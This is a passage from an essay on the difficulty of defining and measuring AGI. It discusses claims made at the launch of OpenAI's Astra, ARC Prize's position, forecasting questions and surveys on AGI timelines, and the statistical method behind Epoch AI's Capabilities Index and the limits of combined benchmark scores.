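When OpenAI launched Astra, its president welcomed "the AGI era". ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI, although OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". These positions are compatible because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, while the games in its benchmark have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. When ARC Prize released the test, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI.

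ARC Prize designs its series of tests to measure the gap that remains between AI and AGI. Whenever systems close the gap on one test, it looks for a harder one. A critic could fairly object that this doesn't tell builders in advance what they must achieve to reach AGI. But it fits the view that a single test can't show that a system is general, though it can show that a system isn't if the system fails at something people can do.

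The economic definition in OpenAI's charter requires quite different evidence, since playing ARC-AGI-3 games is not paid work. TNW reports results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Astra scored around 80 Elo points higher than OpenAI's previous model on a test of long office projects, but about as many points lower on a test that weights tasks by economic value. A lead of 80 Elo points means winning about 61% of direct comparisons. Whether Astra's economic ability rose or fell therefore depends on which kind of work we count.

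Other claims that AGI exists use different standards. Fletcher and Khan report that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, suggested that some current models had reached a kind of AGI, pointing out that Claude could code about as well as the company's best engineers. They also cite Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which claimed that GPT-4 and two related models were already a form of AGI. A court might have had to decide whether that was true because money depended on it, but its ruling would have interpreted a contract without adding to what we know about the models.

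Better tests could settle some questions, such as whether Claude really codes as well as Anthropic's best engineers. We would still have to decide whether coding that well is enough for AGI, and Aguilera Briones found that different families of definition lead to different conclusions about the same systems.

### Forecasting an event without a definition

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have the same weakness. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". On 26 July 2026, before Astra's release, the forecasts were August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second. Each question sets out specific tests, and those for the second include a robot assembling a complicated model car from instructions. Someone who thinks intelligence doesn't require physical skill has reason to ignore that test,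 and perhaps also some of the four-year difference between the forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more demanding definition, which requires an AGI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports that the median expert expected this in 2050, and the median forecaster with an excellent record in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. A person who held both of the median expert's views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%.

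These groups consist of different people, so their definitions can't explain the whole gap. A 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers gives a cleaner comparison, because members of the same profession answered two similar questions. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines that could fully automate every *occupation*, the date was 2116.

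An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and well defined, while "occupation" reminds them of everything else a nurse or a manager does. In any case, when someone quotes only one of the two dates as the researchers' forecast for AGI, their choice of question determines the date.

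Precise wording also has a drawback. Metaculus can score its forecasters fairly because anyone can check whether a system has passed the listed tests, but a system could pass them all without being what most people mean by AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 80% figure is the chance that most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. This avoids relying on a few tests but comes close to the opinion poll that Turing thought absurd.

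### Many tests at once

A defender of benchmarks can reply that the faults of individual tests matter less when many tests agree. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank models. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank models identically, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types.

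Epoch combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets schools compare students who sat different exams. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

If $\alpha_b=0.1$, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, one that is 10 points more capable scores 73%, and one that is 20 points more capable scores 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. Scores from models that took both an easy test and a hard one show how much harder the second is, so we can compare an old model that took only the easy test with a new one that took only the hard test. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It put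 GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026.

The index seems to track something real. A model's results on maths tests help predict its results on other kinds of tests, which wouldn't happen if benchmark scores were mostly noise or accidents of design. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, found that estimated capability rose steadily over time, although the calculation doesn't use release dates. Combining tests also helps reduce measurement error, since a few faulty coding problems have little effect on a score that draws on 41 benchmarks.

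The correlations are less impressive for comparisons between similar models. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.68 means that two benchmarks rank about one pair of models in four in opposite orders. Some of the agreement also comes from including models from different years, as Epoch AI warns. Taller children know more words because older children are taller and have had longer to learn, but among children of the same age, height predicts vocabulary much less well. Similarly, a model from 2026 beats one from 2022 at almost everything, which makes benchmarks look alike even if they give different rankings of the models a buyer is choosing between today.

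A shared design can also raise correlations between benchmarks. In a subset of their benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept label. Rankings were especially similar among tests graded by another language model.

Researchers also disagree about how many abilities the scores reflect. The *ADELE technical blog* lists one study that found a single factor, another that found three, and an analysis by Epoch that found two. It attributes the differences mainly to which models and tests the researchers included. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the second factor is small and only borderline statistically significant. Models that score high on it, such as Anthropic's Claude models, tend to be good at long tasks but worse at vision and maths.

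Even a single strong factor wouldn't show that any model is general. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that such a factor, like the *g factor* in people, describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities there are. Suppose every model scores zero on a test of remembering what it learned last week. The test can't rank the models, so it doesn't weaken the correlations among the other tests. A common factor could look just as strong even though every model lacks this ability.

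Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve with repeated attempts, and reported in July that the systems seemed to struggle to do so. Two months later, Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than most people. The board game takes many attempts to master, while the ARC-AGI-3 games reward quick discovery, so anyone asking whether AI "learns from experience" has to say which kind of learning they mean.

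The choice of tests can also change which model comes first. When Astra was released, TNW reported that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, another combined score, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis soon replaced that index with version 4.2, which had harder tasks and more private questions, and then with version 4.3. When it announced version 4.3 in September 2026, the two models tied for first place with 53 points each. The newer versions may well be better, but any such index has to weight each test, and correlations among the tests don't determine how much each ability *should* count.

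Finally, an index has no natural units. The post *General capability* compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Epoch's index rose 17 points from GPT-5 to Astra, which lets us predict how much better Astra will do on the benchmarks in the index. But no number on the scale marks where a model becomes AGI, and adding another benchmark wouldn't change that.
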